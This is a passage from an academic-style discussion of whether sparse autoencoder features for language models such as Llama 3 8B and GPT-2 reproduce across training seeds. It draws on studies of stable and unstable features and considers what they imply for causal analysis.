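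Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders trained from different random seeds often learn different dictionaries of features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and two of about 33,000 features for the smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a plausible description does not show that a feature will reappear. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of what the model uses.

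Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one autoencoder reappeared in about 75% of the others. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but it levelled off at about 8%. An older type of autoencoder had under 1% unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

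Although the individual unstable features differed between seeds, together they covered much the same subspace, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data whose true features they knew. When 20 of the 100 features lay in a shared plane, the autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly but divided the plane differently with each seed. This ambiguity resembles the unknown rotation in a world model's latents, but it is confined to part of the space.

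This suggests that verdicts involving only stable features should be fairly reproducible, and that we can treat several unstable features as one block if they share a subspace. Neither study tests these ideas, and using a block would again hide any preemption inside it. Halpern's definition also requires us to be able to set all the features independently, which is impossible when a dictionary has more features than the layer has neurons, as most do.

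Stability is at least a useful check. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although an automatic interpretation method gave many of the features high scores. But, like agreement between networks, stability does not show that a feature matches a variable in the world.
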